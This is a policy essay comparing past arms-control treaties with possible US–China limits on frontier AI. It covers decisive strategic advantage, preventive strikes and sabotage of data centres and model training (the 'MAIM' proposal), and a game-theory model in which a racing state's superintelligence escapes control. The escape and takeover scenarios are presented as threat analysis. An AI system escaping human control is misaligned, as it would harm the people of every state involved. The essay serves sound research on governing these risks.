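A commitment problem is most serious when power could shift far and quickly, the other side would notice too late, and breaking the deal would bring large gains. Several features of the three sets of agreements reduced these dangers.

| Feature | Clearest example | What it reduces |
|---|---|---|
| Limiting objects that are large, slow to build and easy to see | Battleships in 1922, missile silos in 1972 | Speed of the shift, late detection |
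| Physical destruction | Battleships scrapped after 1922 | Speed of the shift |
| Exchange in small steps | Missiles destroyed over three years after 1988 | Size of the shift at any one time |
| Geographic limits | Pacific bases in 1922 | Size of the shift |
| Purpose-built or third-party monitoring | The X-ray scanner of the INF Treaty | Late detection |
| Withdrawal with notice | Two years' notice in the Washington treaty | Late detection |
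| Linked concessions | Fewer Japanese ships for fewer American bases | Gain from breaking the deal |
| Domestic law and budgets | Congress's votes on ships and missile defence | Speed of the shift, late detection |

Negotiators can choose to limit the part of a weapon that is large or slow to build. Japan began building the battleship *Yamato* in November 1937 and did not finish until December 1941, so its rivals had years to respond. A navy could cheat by making a ship slightly heavier than it claimed, but it would gain little.

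Physical destruction lengthens the time a state needs to rearm. If the United States had only stopped work on a battleship that was 80% complete, it could have finished the ship fairly quickly. The Washington treaty gave navies six months from its entry into force to make most of the ships they were giving up useless, by removing their guns, ammunition and other essential equipment. Navies then had another year to sink the ships, break them up or, in a few cases, convert them into targets. A state that changed its mind would have to build a new ship. But it would still have its shipyards and engineers, so destruction works less well when a weapon depends more on knowledge than on materials.

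Even when both sides agree to destroy weapons, one may fear that it will finish while the other stops partway. Small steps reduce this risk. The INF Treaty spread the destruction over three years while inspectors watched, and either the United States or the Soviet Union could have halted if the other did. Both also kept thousands of other nuclear weapons, so no single batch of missiles was decisive. The American and Soviet plans of 1946 were riskier because the first large step in each would have exposed one side immediately.

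Geographic limits leave weapons intact but make them less useful for attack. The freeze on fortifying Pacific bases reduced what America's extra battleships could do near Japan, so the ratio between the two fleets mattered less. The freeze also made each side's restraint depend on the other's. If Japan had built more battleships than the treaty allowed, the United States could have fortified Guam.

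Linked concessions work best when both sides would take about as long to reverse their own. Ships and bases, for example, both take years to build. The 1912 bargain of German ships for British neutrality lacked this balance, but the 1972 agreements came closer. The United States limited its missile defences, the Soviet Union stopped adding land-based launchers, and neither could build quickly enough to gain from breaking the deal.

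Satellites and spies can watch large objects without permission, but purpose-built monitoring requires the other side's cooperation. It is designed to answer one question, such as whether a missile is an SS-20, and to reveal as little else as possible. A third party can do the same job by inspecting sites and reporting only whether a state has complied. Egel and Vaynman's example is the International Atomic Energy Agency. Both governments have to believe the inspectors are competent, impartial and able to keep secrets. None of the agreements of 1922, 1972 or 1987 relied on a third party, so they are no evidence that rival great powers would trust one.

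A right to withdraw can make a leading state more willing to sign a treaty, as it did with supporters of missile defence in 1972. A notice period also warns the other side. The Washington treaty required two years' notice, less time than it took to build a battleship, and would end for everyone once one country left. It also required navies to tell each other when they started and finished each replacement ship. The ABM and INF treaties required only six months' notice. Withdrawal clauses don't protect against secret cheating, but they let a government that wants to leave do so openly instead of cheating.

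Domestic law and budgets can make a promise more credible because a government that needs its legislature's approval cannot rearm quickly or in secret. Soviet officials could follow the debates over the Safeguard missile defence system and see how hard it would be for Nixon to build a large one. The United States had no comparable way to judge Soviet intentions. Such restraint lasts only as long as it has political support, as Japan showed when its navy removed the officers who supported the naval treaties.

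### How long the agreements lasted

The Washington treaty was in force from August 1923 until the end of 1936. It left the number of cruisers, destroyers and submarines largely unlimited, and a conference at Geneva in 1927 failed to limit them. A second treaty, signed in London in 1930, did so. According to NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, it also extended the pause in battleship building until 1936. Japan's withdrawal then ended the ratios. The United States, Britain and France agreed on weaker limits in 1936, but these soon collapsed as other countries rearmed.

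The SALT I freeze on launchers was due to last only five years, until 1977, although both countries kept observing it while they negotiated a replacement. The ABM Treaty lasted thirty years. Egel and Vaynman point out that it survived the illegal Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk. The treaty had set up a joint commission where the two sides could raise complaints.

The United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002. The Soviet Union had collapsed, Russia could not afford a race in missile defences, and American officials wanted protection against countries such as North Korea. The power-shift account predicts this kind of exit. The United States had accepted the limit when it doubted it could use its technical lead, and it withdrew once it had the money and political support to do so.

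The INF Treaty lasted from 1988 to 2019, but it allowed inspections for only the first thirteen years, so they ended in 2001. In 2014, the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, which Russia denied. The United States withdrew in 2019. American officials also complained that China, which had never joined, had built a large force of similar missiles. We can't know whether continued inspections would have prevented the violation, since a state can develop a new missile away from the sites that inspectors visit.

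Four agreements are too few to show how long arms limits usually last, but none of these ended with one side suddenly revealing a decisive new force. The United States and Japan gave formal notice before leaving, after years of warning that the balance of power or their own politics had changed. The agreements prevented sudden advantages better than they kept governments interested in restraint.

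### Whether leaders gave up anything they wanted

Critics of arms control argue that treaties merely confirm an existing balance, a view Maurer discusses in *The Purposes of Arms Control*. If so, leading states may sign only when they have lost interest in a weapon, and the agreements' design deserves little credit.

A good deal of evidence supports this objection. Hughes promised not to build bases that he thought Congress would never fund. Laird and Packard favoured strict limits on missile defences only after the Senate had almost rejected their own programme. Even giving up the American battleships was less of a sacrifice if Congress was likely to abandon some of them anyway.

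But the leaders behaved as though they were giving up something valuable. In 1921, the United States, Britain and Japan bargained hard over individual battleships. Laird and Packard later tried to reverse their concession. After failing to win an advantage in the number of sites, they proposed that the United States place thousands of short-range interceptors next to its missile silos while the Soviet Union kept only its defences around Moscow. Nixon turned them down because he thought the Soviet Union would accept only equality. Under the INF Treaty, the United States destroyed modern missiles, including the Pershing II, which it had begun to deploy only four years before signing.

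States also began building the banned weapons soon after the limits ended. Japan started work on *Yamato* within a year. The United States began installing missile interceptors in Alaska two years after it left the ABM Treaty, and it tested a ground-launched cruise missile less than three weeks after it left the INF Treaty. By the end, at least, the treaties were keeping governments from doing things they wanted to do. The evidence is weaker for the treaties' early years, since governments may have wanted different things when they signed.

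The objection also assumes that a government's interest in a weapon does not depend on its rivals. Congress was reluctant to pay for a larger navy in 1921, when Japan seemed willing to accept limits. It became much more willing after 1934, as the treaties collapsed. Without an agreement in 1922, Japanese shipbuilding might have changed Congress's mind much earlier. A treaty can therefore help even a leader that would prefer not to build, because it makes a rival less likely to start a race the leader would feel obliged to join.

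The objection is still right that this evidence is limited. In 1922 and 1972, the United States gave up leads that it might not have been able to pay for, and in 1987 the Soviet Union gave up one that was already shrinking. None of these governments had both confidence that its lead would grow and secure funding to pursue it. Reagan came closer to that position at Reykjavik, where he refused to accept limits.

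## How far frontier AI could shift power between states

American leaders must now make a judgement about frontier AI much like the one Reagan made about missile defence at Reykjavik. The commitment problem gives them a reason to refuse limits only if AI can shift relative power greatly and quickly, or if they or their Chinese counterparts believe it can.

Much of the debate is about systems more capable than today's. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do most intellectual tasks at least as well as people. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than any person.

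### Decisive strategic advantage

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for its holder to impose its will on all rivals and keep that position. The American nuclear monopoly fell well short of this, since it did not stop the Soviet Union from building its own bomb.

A decisive advantage would be the largest possible power shift, and it would make the commitment problem as severe as possible. A state that expected to gain one might sincerely promise to share the benefits, but once it had the advantage, nobody could punish it for breaking the promise.

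Arguments that AI could provide such an advantage usually start with AI research itself. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, describe how AI that helps design better AI and better chips could set off a self-reinforcing cycle. They think the work of today's AI coding agents may be an early stage of it. They also cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts. More than half of the participants thought that once AI outperformed people at most tasks, there was at least an even chance that technology would advance more than ten times as fast within five years.

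A small lead could become a large one if research speeds up. Suppose the leader is seven months ahead when its research becomes ten times faster. By the time the challenger reaches the same point, the leader will have made seventy months of progress at the old pace, or almost six years' worth. The challenger will still be seven months behind in time, but much further behind in what it can build.

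The leading state could use its better AI for cyber attacks. If it could repair the flaws in its own computer systems while disabling a rival's sensors and communications, its existing forces would become much more effective. The rival might not know it had lost power. Rendall and colleagues warn that a state could enter a confrontation unaware that an enemy had already broken into its systems.

Nuclear deterrence is the main obstacle to a decisive advantage, because a state that can destroy its rival's cities is hard to dominate. Some analysts fear that advanced AI could find the submarines and mobile launchers a country relies on for retaliation, or make near-perfect missile defence possible. A state with both capabilities could threaten a nuclear rival with much less fear of the response.

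### The American lead in 2026

The United States leads China in AI models by months. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models and chips, estimated in January 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. By Epoch's measure, the American lead was still a matter of months in September 2026.

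The US lead in computing power looks larger. In a May 2025 count of AI supercomputers, Epoch found that about three-quarters of the computing power was in the United States and 15% was in China. That count is now old, and it covered only 10–20% of the world's total. The United States has since loosened its export controls several times, for example by allowing Nvidia to sell H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which could narrow the gap.

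None of these figures shows that the American lead is growing. The gap in models has moved up and down without a clear trend, although a steady gap in months can mean a growing gap in capability if research is speeding up. A lead in models may matter less than how well a country uses them. A source quoted in The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* thinks a three-month lead could disappear quickly if the other side were better at using AI for military purposes.

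Vaynman and Volpe expect neither country to get far enough ahead to reshape the international order. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues 2025), a collection published by the American research organization RAND, they predict that the major powers will reach each important milestone at about the same time. They also think a state with a temporary lead would avoid dramatic risks because it would be too unsure how big the lead was and how long it would last.

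American officials often talk as though the lead in AI will be decisive. In January 2026, the Pentagon adopted an AI strategy in which it judged moving too slowly to be a greater risk than moving imperfectly. In September, President Trump said "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and that the United States would stay ahead of China. A government that believes the lead will be decisive will see a freeze as a large sacrifice, whatever Epoch's figures show.

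### Fearon's reply

James Fearon, whose work on commitment problems underlies the case for worrying about power shifts, doubts that AI will give one nuclear power a decisive advantage over another. In his chapter of the RAND collection, he argues that even a state with superintelligence would find it extremely hard to escape mutual vulnerability to nuclear attack. Reaching AGI first would therefore not bring a sudden military leap that justified an all-out race or an attack on a rival.

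In his view, nuclear weapons changed international politics because a state can use them to destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. The United States has thousands more warheads but has been unable to force North Korea to give up its weapons.

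Fearon compares a war between conventional powers to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. A conflict between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more about the dispute can win even if it is much weaker.

To escape this situation, a state would need either a first strike that destroyed all of its rival's nuclear weapons or a nearly perfect defence. A first strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stockpiles at almost the same moment. Thousands of steps would have to go right, and nobody could test the whole operation in advance. The rival could also make the task harder by using decoys, or by choosing its plans at random and in secret so that an AI could not predict them.

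A missile defence would face similar problems, and a rival could avoid it by delivering bombs in some other way. Russia is already developing a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently partly because it worries about American missile defences. A desperate state could smuggle small nuclear bombs into its rival's cities in advance. Countries worried that AI could track their submarines at sea could even move some to large lakes, such as Lake Superior or Lake Baikal.

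Fearon also doubts that a brilliant idea for a weapon would quickly change the military balance. A government would still have to build factories, train its forces and settle thousands of small disputes over how to use the weapon. Rivals could respond in the meantime.

He thinks AI could still shift power between states, but only to a limited extent. He accepts that it could help a state seize territory that a nuclear-armed rival does not consider vital. For example, better targeting might help China disable American forces in the western Pacific at the start of an attack on Taiwan. He also thinks a one-sided advantage in cyber attack could greatly strengthen a state's conventional forces, at least for a while.

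Gains in such lesser disputes can be enough for a leading state to refuse a limit. In the earlier example, the leading state refused one for the sake of a rise from 60 to 80 out of 100, far short of domination. Fearon's reply is therefore a stronger argument against panic and preventive war than for the view that a leading state would lose little by accepting a limit.

### How well the reply holds up

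Some of Fearon's critics think that AI could overcome the obstacles to a first strike by making the necessary equipment cheaper to produce, rather than through exceptionally good prediction. The technical essay *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* argues that the main tools already exist in principle, including large networks of surveillance satellites, missile defences in space and more accurate weapons. States cannot yet afford them on the necessary scale, but AI might make them far cheaper by automating most of their design and production.

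This objection is serious because it does not require AI to do anything impossible. But the leader would have to launch enormous numbers of satellites and interceptors, which its rivals would see. Unless AI also made construction extremely fast, the rivals would have time to add decoys or find other ways to deliver their bombs.

How fast power shifts may therefore matter more than the final balance. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani warn that very rapid AI progress could open "windows of vulnerability" before other states had time to adapt. Fearon himself expects countermeasures to take time and bring their own dangers. Even if his conclusion is right about the long run, there could still be a dangerous year or two before then.

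Rendall and colleagues object more generally that a threat can be hard to imagine without being improbable. They compare people guessing what a superintelligence could do to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. Fearon replies that sensible policy discussion becomes impossible if we may credit AI with any power the laws of physics allow. The only rational response, he argues, would then be to destroy all such research everywhere, since even one's own government could not be trusted with the result. His reply is a good reason to examine particular threats one at a time, but it does not show that the unknown ones are small.

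Even if Fearon is right about the technology, governments may act as though he is wrong. Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist writing in the same collection, argues that stability depends on what leaders believe about AI rather than on what it can do. A leader might still order an attack if he wrongly expected a rival to gain the power to disarm his country. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* argues, like Fearon, that AI will not bring easy victories, but predicts restraint only to the extent that policymakers believe this.

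Beliefs about AI's power can change quickly, and some people have reason to exaggerate it. Mueller advises the United States not to oversell the military potential of AGI while it is ahead of an insecure rival. He acknowledges that the government has little control over this, because AI companies attract investment by making large claims. According to the newsletter Import AI, explaining the power of AI to policymakers may prepare them for it but also make an attack more likely.

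### When a challenger might attack

A challenger that expected the leader to gain a decisive advantage might consider a preventive attack. Suppose the two states divide income worth 1 a year for eleven years. The challenger has a 40% chance of winning a war now, and the winner would keep all the income. If a war costs each side 0.5, the challenger can expect 3.9 from attacking.

If the leader will have a decisive advantage from the second year on, it can then take everything without loss. It can therefore offer the challenger at most the first year's income, so the challenger attacks. If AI would instead reduce the challenger's chance of winning to 30%, the challenger could still get up to 4.5 from a peaceful deal.

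| Effect of AI after the first year | Cost of war now to each side | Challenger's gain from attacking | Best peace for the challenger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisive advantage for the leader | 0.5 | 3.9 | 1.0 |
| Challenger's chance falls to 30% | 0.5 | 3.9 | 4.5 |
| Decisive advantage for the leader | 4 | 0.4 | 1.0 |

In the last row, the war costs each side four years' income, as a war between nuclear powers easily could. The challenger then has no reason to attack if the leader lets it have more than 0.4 in the first year, even though it will be helpless afterwards. A real government might be less willing to accept this, but the example shows how nuclear weapons can discourage an attack even when the power shift is enormous.

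Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, offer a more realistic framework. They judge the danger by four variables:

- how the balance of power is likely to shift
- how well an attack would work
- how much it would cost
- whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable

The danger of war is greatest if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the change to be rapid and the first state's lead to last. Burdette and Demelash examine three scenarios and conclude that the probability of war is low. A later version of their paper, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, keeps this conclusion.

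They also find that a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one, which means the leader could become the attacker. This finding is plausible because a state that already had AGI would have direct evidence of its value and might be able to use it to make an attack easier.

China may have little interest in attacking. Mueller points out that China could let American companies do the expensive research and then copy the results, in which case sabotage would destroy work it hoped to use. Rendall and colleagues find few public signs that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence.

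Some Americans have begun to consider US attacks on Chinese data centres. In *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), Jacob Stokes, a former White House official now at the Washington think tank CNAS, urges the government to study how it might stop China from reaching AGI first, including through such strikes, which he recognizes could lead to a general war. Data centres are already military targets, since Iran bombed Amazon's in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026.

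### Mutual sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang 2025) contains the best-known proposal for using such threats to keep the peace. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They expect great powers to sabotage any rival's attempt to dominate the others by building superintelligence. They call the result "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

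According to this argument, rivals have reason to stop a state from building superintelligence whether or not it can control the result. They may lose their independence if it keeps control, and everyone is in danger if it doesn't. Rivals could begin by secretly damaging the training of AI models, then move to open cyber attacks and, as a last resort, bomb data centres. A government that foresees this should decide that the project is not worth starting.

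MAIM would limit AI without a treaty. It relies on the deterrent effect that Debs and Monteiro describe, in which fear of attack keeps a state from arming. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) notes that such a standoff is stable only if each side can see the other's projects well enough and can disrupt them.

Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, argues that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. He also doubts that either would know when to strike. AI improves in many small steps, and no obvious threshold separates an acceptable project from an intolerable one. If one state reached superintelligence before its rival attacked, it might be able to block the attack.

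States can also protect their AI projects. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum 2025) points out that if these projects became very resistant to cyber attacks and other sabotage, deterrence would depend on threats to use missiles. The milder steps that were supposed to make MAIM less dangerous than a war would no longer work.

The sabotage is also hard to deter. A state that is far behind might gladly lose some of its own data centres in exchange for crippling the leader's, so a threat to retaliate in kind may not stop it. A threat of harsher retaliation is less believable, particularly after a small attack that nobody can confidently trace.

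The comparison with the Cold War is also misleading. Nuclear deterrence kept the peace because each side could retaliate after being attacked, so neither had a good reason to strike first. MAIM requires both sides to stay ready to strike first, based on uncertain intelligence. Mazarr and two RAND colleagues warned that this could become "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

Hendrycks and his co-authors are right that rivals will not calmly accept a threat to their survival. That is a good reason to expect some sabotage, but a weaker reason to expect sabotage to keep the peace. A few successful cyber attacks might delay the leader without persuading it to stop, as happened with Iraq after the Osirak raid.

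### Resilience and restraint

Mazarr would reduce the danger of attack by making it less useful. He expects superintelligence to emerge gradually and unevenly, with great progress in some fields and little in others, so no single moment would give one country complete control. He recommends that the United States do four things:

- promise not to attack China's AI projects, and show restraint in how it uses its own AI
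- gather better intelligence on AI progress and accidents
- keep investing in AI so that it does not fall far behind
- make its AI industry and the rest of society better able to withstand attacks

He considers the last of these the most important. The United States could hide, disperse and defend its data centres, and prepare essential services to operate during a crisis. China would then have less to gain from an attack, and the United States would have less to fear from a sudden Chinese breakthrough.

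In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) similarly propose that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter its rivals' AI-enabled weapons. Their strategy aims to avoid disaster whatever course AI takes and to keep as many options open as possible, rather than to win the race or slow it.

These proposals depend less on intelligence about rivals than MAIM does, because a better-protected data centre is useful even if nobody knows how advanced the rival's AI is. Their drawbacks are that governments pay for defences in advance, an attacker can look for the weakest point, and private companies may resist measures that make them less efficient. Mueller also notes that a state cannot make its AI industry as secure as possible while leaving it vulnerable enough to reassure its rivals.

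Mazarr's plan depends on his forecast of gradual progress. If AI research suddenly became ten times faster, resilience might still protect data centres from sabotage, but it could do little to reassure a challenger that expected to fall years behind. Mazarr admits that crossing a single profound threshold could change both countries' calculations, although he does not expect this to happen.

### What the danger of attack means for a leader

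A leader has more reason to accept limits if it expects a race to provoke an attack. In the earlier four-year example, building a new weapon leaves the leader 55 better off than a permanent freeze would. Suppose building might provoke an attack but the freeze would not. If an attack would leave the leader 165 worse off, it should prefer the freeze only if the chance of attack is above one in three. If an attack would leave it 1,100 worse off, as a nuclear war might, a chance above 5% would be enough.

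Burdette and Demelash's low estimate of the chance of attack does not settle whether the leader has reason to accept a limit, because they do not give a single percentage and the losses could be immense. But the leader can also lower that chance without giving up its lead, by protecting its data centres or promising restraint. When those options are available, fear of attack is a weak reason to accept a limit.

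MAIM would give the leading state a stronger reason to accept a limit if the threat were credible. A state that expected its rivals to wreck its most advanced projects would gain little by pursuing them, so it would give up almost nothing by accepting a limit, and both sides would avoid the damage. American leaders don't seem to expect such sabotage. They behave as though they can stay ahead, and a better-protected AI industry would make them more confident.

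Resilience could nevertheless make limits easier to accept later. A leader that could withstand a surprise from its rival would lose less if the rival cheated on an agreement. If both sides also kept secure nuclear forces, as Fearon expects, winning the race would gain either side less, and the challenger could more easily compensate the leader for stopping.

The strongest reason to accept limits may be the dangers that neither country can reduce by defending itself against the other. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) adds misuse, misalignment and the spread of dangerous AI to a mathematical model of the race, and finds that these shared risks could create conditions for cooperation. These dangers would remain even if each country were certain that the other would never launch a preventive attack.

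## When a frontier AI leader would accept limits

Dangers that threaten both countries give the leader in frontier AI a reason to want a limit, but it may still refuse one if it fears what its rival will do. The theory and the historical cases suggest seven conditions that make a leader more likely to accept:

1. It expects its lead to shrink.
2. It fears loss of control so much that winning the race is worth less to it.
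3. It expects that continuing would provoke an attack.
4. It could see cheating in time to respond.
5. The limit would leave it ahead.
6. The challenger can offer something lasting in return.
7. Opinion at home already resists the build-up.

A leader does not need all seven conditions to accept limits. A shrinking lead, fear of losing control, danger of attack or opposition at home could each make it want to stop. It will probably still refuse if it cannot detect cheating or if the limit would let the challenger overtake it. Compensation matters most to a leader that has no other reason to stop.

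### Reasons to stop

A leader that expects to lose its lead may propose a freeze, but a challenger that is catching up has reason to refuse, as Germany did before the First World War. The leader may also do better by slowing the challenger than by stopping its own work. The United States can try to slow China by restricting exports of advanced chips, which costs American chip makers some sales but does not hold back American AI developers.

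Fear of losing control has to be strong to outweigh the gains from winning. In the earlier four-year example, the leader gets 295 if it builds the new weapon and 240 under a permanent freeze. If building also carries a 15% chance of a catastrophe that leaves the leader with nothing, it is worth about 251, which is still more than the freeze. The leader would prefer the freeze if the chance were above 19%, or if it also counted losses outside the dispute, such as the lives of its own people.

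The leader must also believe that stopping would make it safer. If the challenger would build the same dangerous system anyway, the leader would face much the same risk and also lose the race.

The danger of attack is a weaker reason to accept a limit, because the leader can also reduce that danger by protecting its data centres.

Opposition at home helped produce the agreements of 1922 and 1972, when Congress could stop a build-up by refusing to pay for it. Private companies pay for most frontier AI development, so its opponents cannot stop it by voting down a budget. They have to pass a law, which usually needs the president's signature, or persuade the companies to slow down.

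### Protection against a rival that continues

How quickly a leader needs to detect cheating depends on how quickly it could resume its own work. This is harder to judge for AI than it was for warships. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI systems are harder to count than planes or missiles, and that measurements of their capabilities are imprecise and often wrong.

Some kinds of information could even make a race more dangerous. In a model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, competitors who know too much about each other's progress are more likely to neglect safety. Monitoring would therefore be safer if it showed whether each side was keeping to the limit without showing how close each was to superintelligence.

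The design of a limit determines whether the leader stays ahead. Suppose Chinese models are seven months behind American ones. A ceiling at the level of today's best American model would stop American developers immediately, while Chinese developers could continue for about seven months, until they caught up. The United States would still have more computing power, so it could probably move ahead again if the agreement collapsed. A freeze on computing power would protect more of the American lead, but China could then refuse for the same reason it has given for staying out of nuclear arms talks.

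China could offer better trade terms, reliable supplies of minerals or limits on its nuclear forces. It could reverse a trade concession within weeks, so the United States would have to be able to resume work just as quickly. A limit on missiles would last longer, because new missiles take years to build, but it would also weaken China against its other rivals.

### A model of racing and pausing

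Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, use game theory to work out when two states would stop racing to build superintelligence. Each state chooses once, either to race or to pause. If a state races and wins, there is a 15% chance that its superintelligence escapes control and ruins both countries. A state that pauses takes no such risk but is slower. The best choice depends on four quantities:

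- Δ is the capability gap, which combines computing power, research progress and wealth. A larger gap makes the leader more likely to win.
- W is the winner's advantage. If it is 1, the winner takes everything, and if it is 0, the loser does just as well.
- C is the cost of uncontrolled superintelligence, compared with the value of winning safely.
- σ is uncertainty about whether and how anyone can build superintelligence. When it is high, the gap matters less.

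Winning safely is worth 1, losing safely is worth 1 − W, and a catastrophe is worth −C. An outcome is stable if neither state could do better by changing only its own choice. There are four possibilities.

| What the states do | Name in the paper | When it happens |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | Safe Harmony | A catastrophe would be extremely costly |
| Both race | Preemption | A catastrophe would cost less, especially if the states are nearly level |
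| Both pause or both race, depending on what each expects | Trust | The cost is in between and the states are nearly level |
| The leader pauses and the challenger races | Subversion | The cost is in between and the gap is large |

For example, suppose that Δ is 0.2, σ is 0.1 and W is 1. If both states make the same choice, the leader's chance of winning is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/σ)),

or about 88%. If only the challenger races, its odds improve by a factor of e^B, where B is 0.15 divided by σ, or 1.5. The leader's chance of winning then falls to 62%.

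Now suppose that C is 2, so a catastrophe is twice as far below losing as winning is above it. The formulas in the paper's appendix give these results:

| | Challenger pauses | Challenger races |
|---|---|---|
| Leader pauses | Leader 0.88, challenger 0.12 | Leader 0.51, challenger 0.21 |
| Leader races | Leader 0.53, challenger −0.26 | Leader 0.45, challenger −0.20 |

The leader does better by pausing, whether the challenger pauses or races. If the challenger races, the leader's pause reduces the chance of a catastrophe from 15% to about 6%, which matters more to the leader than the resulting drop in its chance of winning. But once the leader pauses, the challenger does better by racing, because racing raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38%.

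If s is the 85% chance that a racing winner keeps control, the leader will pause even against a racing challenger when

C ≥ [sW / (1 − s)] × (e^B − 1) × (1 − P) − 1,

and the challenger will join a leader that has paused when

C ≥ [W / (1 − s)] × (1 − e^(−B)) × P − 1.

In this example, the leader's threshold is 1.35 and the challenger's is 3.56. Both states race if C is below 1.35, only the leader pauses if C is between the two thresholds, and both pause if C is above 3.56.

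The challenger would probably lose a careful race, so it has to fear a catastrophe more than the leader does before it will stop. Convincing the leader that superintelligence is dangerous may therefore only give the challenger a chance to overtake it.

A smaller prize or more uncertainty makes a mutual pause easier. The challenger's threshold falls from 3.56 to 2.19 if the prize (W) is 0.7 instead of 1, and to 1.57 if W stays at 1 but uncertainty (σ) is 0.2. Greater uncertainty helps partly because it reduces how much hurrying adds to a state's chance of winning.

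### A pause that is not a halt

Roussel and colleagues describe a pause as a temporary halt, but in their formulas a state that pauses can still build superintelligence first. The leader in the example has a 62% chance of doing so while paused. The formulas therefore fit slower, safer development better than a moratorium.

A real halt changes the result. If the leader stopped and the challenger continued until it succeeded, the leader would face the same 15% risk of catastrophe as if it had raced, but with no chance of winning. It would therefore never halt alone, however terrible the catastrophe.

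A mutual halt could still hold. Suppose each state values today's situation at 0.5, halfway between losing and winning. If its rival halts, a state that races will win, which is worth 0.85 − 0.15C, so it does better to halt too if C is above about 2.3. But if either state expects the other to race, it will race as well.

*The Manhattan Trap* (2025), by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, similarly argues that a race to superintelligence defeats itself because the beliefs that make it attractive also make it dangerous. If the winner could dominate everyone else, its rivals would have reason to go to war to prevent this, and a state rushing to win would be more likely to lose control of what it built.

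According to Roussel and colleagues, Katzke and Futerman see the AI race as a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma, because each state would rather stop if it were confident that the other would stop too. If Katzke and Futerman are right, reassurance could be enough to end the race.

The argument that racing to build superintelligence is dangerous is strongest against people who claim both that superintelligence would bring world domination and that the race would be safe. It is weaker against a government that expects large but limited gains, because such gains would give its rivals less reason to attack. A government might also accept that racing is dangerous but consider losing the race worse.

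Neither argument fully addresses the commitment problem. In the model, each state chooses only once. A real moratorium would have to last for years while chips improved and researchers found cheaper ways to train AI, both of which would shorten the time a state needed to break out. Two governments might sincerely prefer a halt today, yet each might still fear what the other would do in five years.

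Treating racing and pausing as the only options is also too simple, because a government could limit only the most dangerous research, or require more testing while development continued. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge this, and suggest that extra safety work without a pause might be the best choice in some circumstances.

The 15% risk is based on surveys of AI researchers. The median estimate of the chance of human extinction is often around 5%, but between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes about as bad as extinction. The 15% figure is a judgement about how to combine such answers. The model also uses it to set how much faster a racing state goes. If it were 5%, the leader in the example would pause alone when C was between 0.47 and 5.9, a much wider range than at 15%.

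Each government's own beliefs matter most, and the two may disagree, but Roussel and colleagues give both states the same C. They argue governments are becoming more worried, citing open letters, opinion polls, President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety and the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park that year. But concern among researchers and voters is poor evidence of what a particular president believes, and President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office.

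### What the two governments agreed in 2026

In September 2026, Trump and Xi Jinping described AI very differently. Trump, who had recently called fears about AI a hoax, told the United Nations General Assembly on 22 September that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control the technology. The next day, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI asked the UN Security Council for shared international rules.

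American diplomats were less dismissive. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States had proposed to China that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026). Bessent had met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng that week. China's commerce ministry called this the countries' first dialogue on AI, although American and Chinese officials had already discussed AI risks in Geneva in May 2024, when Biden was president.

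Hours before he met Xi at the White House on 24 September, Trump wrote that AI would be a big topic but that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is". He added that this was China's position too and that the Justice Department was America's guardrail. Xi said publicly that the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control.

*'Always under human control'* (Stan, 2026) quotes the Chinese foreign ministry's account of the private talks between Xi and Trump. Xi proposes that the two countries continue their dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse of AI, and Trump agrees that AI "concerns the future of humanity" and favours more cooperation. The White House had not published its own account by the next morning, so this is China's version of what Trump said.

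Both governments then published lists of what they had agreed. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) and Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) both include a communication channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with another exchange due in or by November. The White House called AI "super intelligence", Trump's new name for it, and said both sides had agreed to use the term, but the Chinese text calls it AI.

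Neither list limits what anyone may build. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to use the channel or what each side would have to report. A government might also hesitate to report an accident that showed a rival how its own systems could fail.

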